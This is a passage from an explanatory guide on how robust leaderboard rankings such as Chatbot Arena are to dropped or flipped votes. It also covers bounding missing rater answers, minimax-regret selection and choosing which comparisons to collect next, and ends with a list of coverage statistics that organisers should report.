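| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 77 |
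| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | none found |

Flipping a vote between two equally good models moves their scores twice as far as dropping it, because the flip takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Each of the nine added votes agrees with the existing ranking, but even an expected win raises a model's score slightly. An organiser who chose the next few comparisons could therefore change the leader in a near-tie without any unusual votes.

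The two studies report different numbers of deletions, two and five, needed to change the leader in the human Chatbot Arena data. Their counts match on three of the seven datasets, but the 2026 search needed more deletions on the other four, including ten times as many on WebDev Arena. Neither paper explains the difference on Chatbot Arena, and ties do not account for it because both studies weight them in the same way. The most likely reason is that both use approximate searches, which find a set of votes whose removal changes the leader but do not prove that it is the smallest such set. Such a count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the smallest number of votes whose removal could change the result.

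Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to reverse the order of two models so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. They measured this at the boundary in each ranking that was closest to such a reversal, not at first place. On the human Chatbot Arena data, that boundary was between the 22nd and 23rd models. It took two deletions to reverse their order and 19 to also separate their intervals.

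### What a small count means

These tests look for the most damaging changes possible, and nobody expects real data to go missing that way. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes barely changed the order. Even 30 targeted flips lowered the rank correlation with the original order only to about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs changed places.

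The leader was so easy to replace mainly because the top two models were nearly tied. After removing every vote that involved the second-placed model, Huang and colleagues needed 38 deletions to change the leader. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63. The basketball results in the table also suggest that close competition causes the problem, rather than something peculiar to chatbots or their voters.

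Suppose two models have 4,000 votes each, against opponents they beat 75% of the time, and we delete two votes to try to reverse their order. The standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.052 in log-odds, or 9 points on Arena's scale. Deleting one loss raises a model's score by about 0.001, so deleting two votes can reverse the order only if the gap is below about 0.002, a twenty-fifth of the standard error. The ordinary confidence interval for a gap that small would include zero, so the order was unknown before any votes were deleted.

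The test is more useful when the interval suggests a clear winner. In the same example, reversing a gap of two standard errors takes about 100 deletions, or 2.5% of one model's votes. If each model had 400 votes, it would take about 28 deletions, or 7%. Larger datasets can look more fragile in percentage terms even when the statistical evidence is equally strong. An analyst should compare the number of deletions with the number expected from ordinary sampling noise for a gap of that size. A much smaller number suggests that a few votes have unusual influence, and the analyst should inspect them.

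### Put bounds on the missing answers

An organiser can drop votes to see what the result would be with fewer answers, and calculate bounds to see what it could be if every rater had judged every output. Suppose 100 raters are choosing between two outputs, and each rater approves or disapproves of every output they see.

| Output | Raters who saw it | Approvals | Approval among those asked | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
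|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45 | 85 |
| Y | 80 | 50 | 62.5% | 50 | 70 |

X's total would be 45 if all 40 raters who haven't seen it disapproved, and 85 if they all approved. Y has 20 missing answers, so its total would be between 50 and 70. An output is a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling in the missing answers, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. Both X and Y are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner, although X's approval rate is 12.5 percentage points higher among the raters who were asked.

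How seriously to take these extremes depends on why the answers are missing. If the organiser chose at random who saw each output, X's lead has a typical error of only about 4 points, so X is very probably the panel's favourite. If the organiser showed X mainly to teachers, the other raters could easily be less keen. Assuming Y's approval stays at 62.5%, X loses if fewer than 44% of the remaining 40 raters approve of it. The organiser can then judge whether approval that far below the observed 75% is plausible, rather than knowing only that it is possible.

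### Choose the smallest possible regret

The organiser may have to choose before the missing answers arrive. Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, propose choosing the output with the smallest maximum regret. An output's regret is the true winner's score minus that output's score, and its maximum regret is the largest regret that any way of filling in the missing answers could produce.

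If the organiser chooses X, the worst case is that X gets 45 approvals and Y gets 70, a regret of 25. If they choose Y, the worst case is that Y gets 50 and X gets 85, a regret of 35. X is therefore the minimax-regret choice, even though Y has the higher guaranteed total.

This rule can select an output that has no chance of winning. In a version of one of Lu and Boutilier's examples, 41 raters each give a point to their two favourite outputs. Output B is certain to have 20 points. A and C could each have anywhere from 10 to 31, but the known answers guarantee that at least one of them has 21 or more. The rule still selects B, because B can trail the winner by at most 11 points, while A or C could trail by 21. An organiser who wants a safe compromise might prefer B, but one who needs the actual winner should collect more answers.

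For rankings, Lu and Boutilier calculate the worst case one rater at a time. Suppose there are ten outputs scored by the Borda rule, and the analyst wants to know how badly A could do against B. If a rater has said only that they prefer A to B, the worst case places B directly below A, which gives A a lead of one point. If the rater has said only that they prefer B to A, or has said nothing, the worst case puts B first and A last, which gives B a lead of nine points.

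Bounds are therefore most useful for a small panel in which each rater has judged much of a shortlist. In an arena, where a typical voter compares a few models out of more than a hundred, the bounds would be correct but would leave nearly every model as a possible winner.

The same idea can give each output a range of possible ranks. This is easy with approvals, because an output's best possible rank is one plus the number of outputs whose lowest total exceeds its highest. It is much harder with partial rankings. Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) prove in *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* that finding the exact best or worst rank is NP-hard for every positional scoring rule, so no known method is fast on all large cases. But for rules with modest point values, such as Borda, a computer can efficiently check whether an output is certain to finish in the top three,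 or in any other small top group of fixed size.

### Use the bounds to choose the next questions

Maximum regret also shows which missing answers matter most. In the example with 100 raters, the maximum regret from choosing X is Y's highest possible total minus X's lowest possible total. Each new approval of X or disapproval of Y reduces it by one. If the remaining raters resemble those already asked, the organiser should ask about X first, because a question about X will reduce the maximum regret by 0.75 on average, compared with 0.375 for a question about Y.

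X needs 25 more approvals to guarantee at least a tie. At the current approval rate, getting them would take about 33 questions, compared with 60 to fill every blank. If the remaining raters like X much less, the organiser can switch to asking about Y. For example, if only 12 of the 40 raters who haven't judged X approve of it, X would finish with 57 approvals, and the result would depend on Y's missing answers.

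Lu and Boutilier's method for choosing comparisons similarly identifies, at each step, the minimax-regret choice and the rival that could beat it by the most. It then picks the rater and question that could reduce that gap most. They tested it with the Borda rule on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It identified the winner with certainty after an average of 11.8 comparisons per person, against 20.6 with random questions and about 25 to learn a whole ranking.

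On 3,662 ballots from a 2002 election in Dublin with 12 candidates, the method needed 18.6 comparisons per voter, and random questions needed 31.2. A good approximation took far fewer comparisons. The method reduced the maximum regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, while random questions needed 24 to reach that level. These ballots came from the 8% of voters who had ranked every candidate, so the test is weaker evidence about voters who have no opinion on most of the list.

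Certainty still takes many comparisons. The sushi result took about 59,000, while Bentert and Skowron's simulations suggest that a few hundred random comparisons are often enough to find an output close to the best. Certainty is worth paying for when the panel itself has the authority to decide, as in a vote among members of an organisation. When the raters are only a sample of the public, the organiser would usually do better to spend the money on new raters.

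For Bradley-Terry rankings, an organiser can instead use the influence estimates from the dropped-vote test to choose which votes to collect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that adding 25 well-chosen votes to the human Chatbot Arena data, an increase of only 0.04%, reduced a measure of total uncertainty by about 1%. Adding votes at random slightly increased that uncertainty. The measure counts only the votes that each model takes part in, so it could miss a weak link between two groups of models. An organiser should therefore use the measure alongside effective resistance.

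### What to report about coverage

Readers can judge a result only if they know which judgments lie behind it. A published dataset or ranking should state:

- how the organiser recruited the raters, how many took part, the median number of judgments per rater and the share that came from the most active 1%
- how many votes each output and each pair received, including pairs with none, broken down by group of raters and by period
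- how the organiser chose the pairs, with the selection probabilities and any weights in the analysis
- how many questions raters skipped or marked as ties, and which raters or votes the organiser removed and why
- whether a code links each rater's answers, and how long it lasts
- the standard error for the least certain pair that the ranking claims to separate, and any links that the comparison depends on
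- confidence intervals from resampling by rater, beside those from resampling by vote
- the smallest number of dropped votes found to change the main conclusion, with the search method and the effect of random deletions
- for a fixed panel, the lowest and highest total that each output could reach

Most of these are totals, so an organiser can publish them even when privacy prevents releasing prompts or individual votes. Counts for very small groups of raters could reveal how one person voted, so the organiser may need to merge those groups before publishing.
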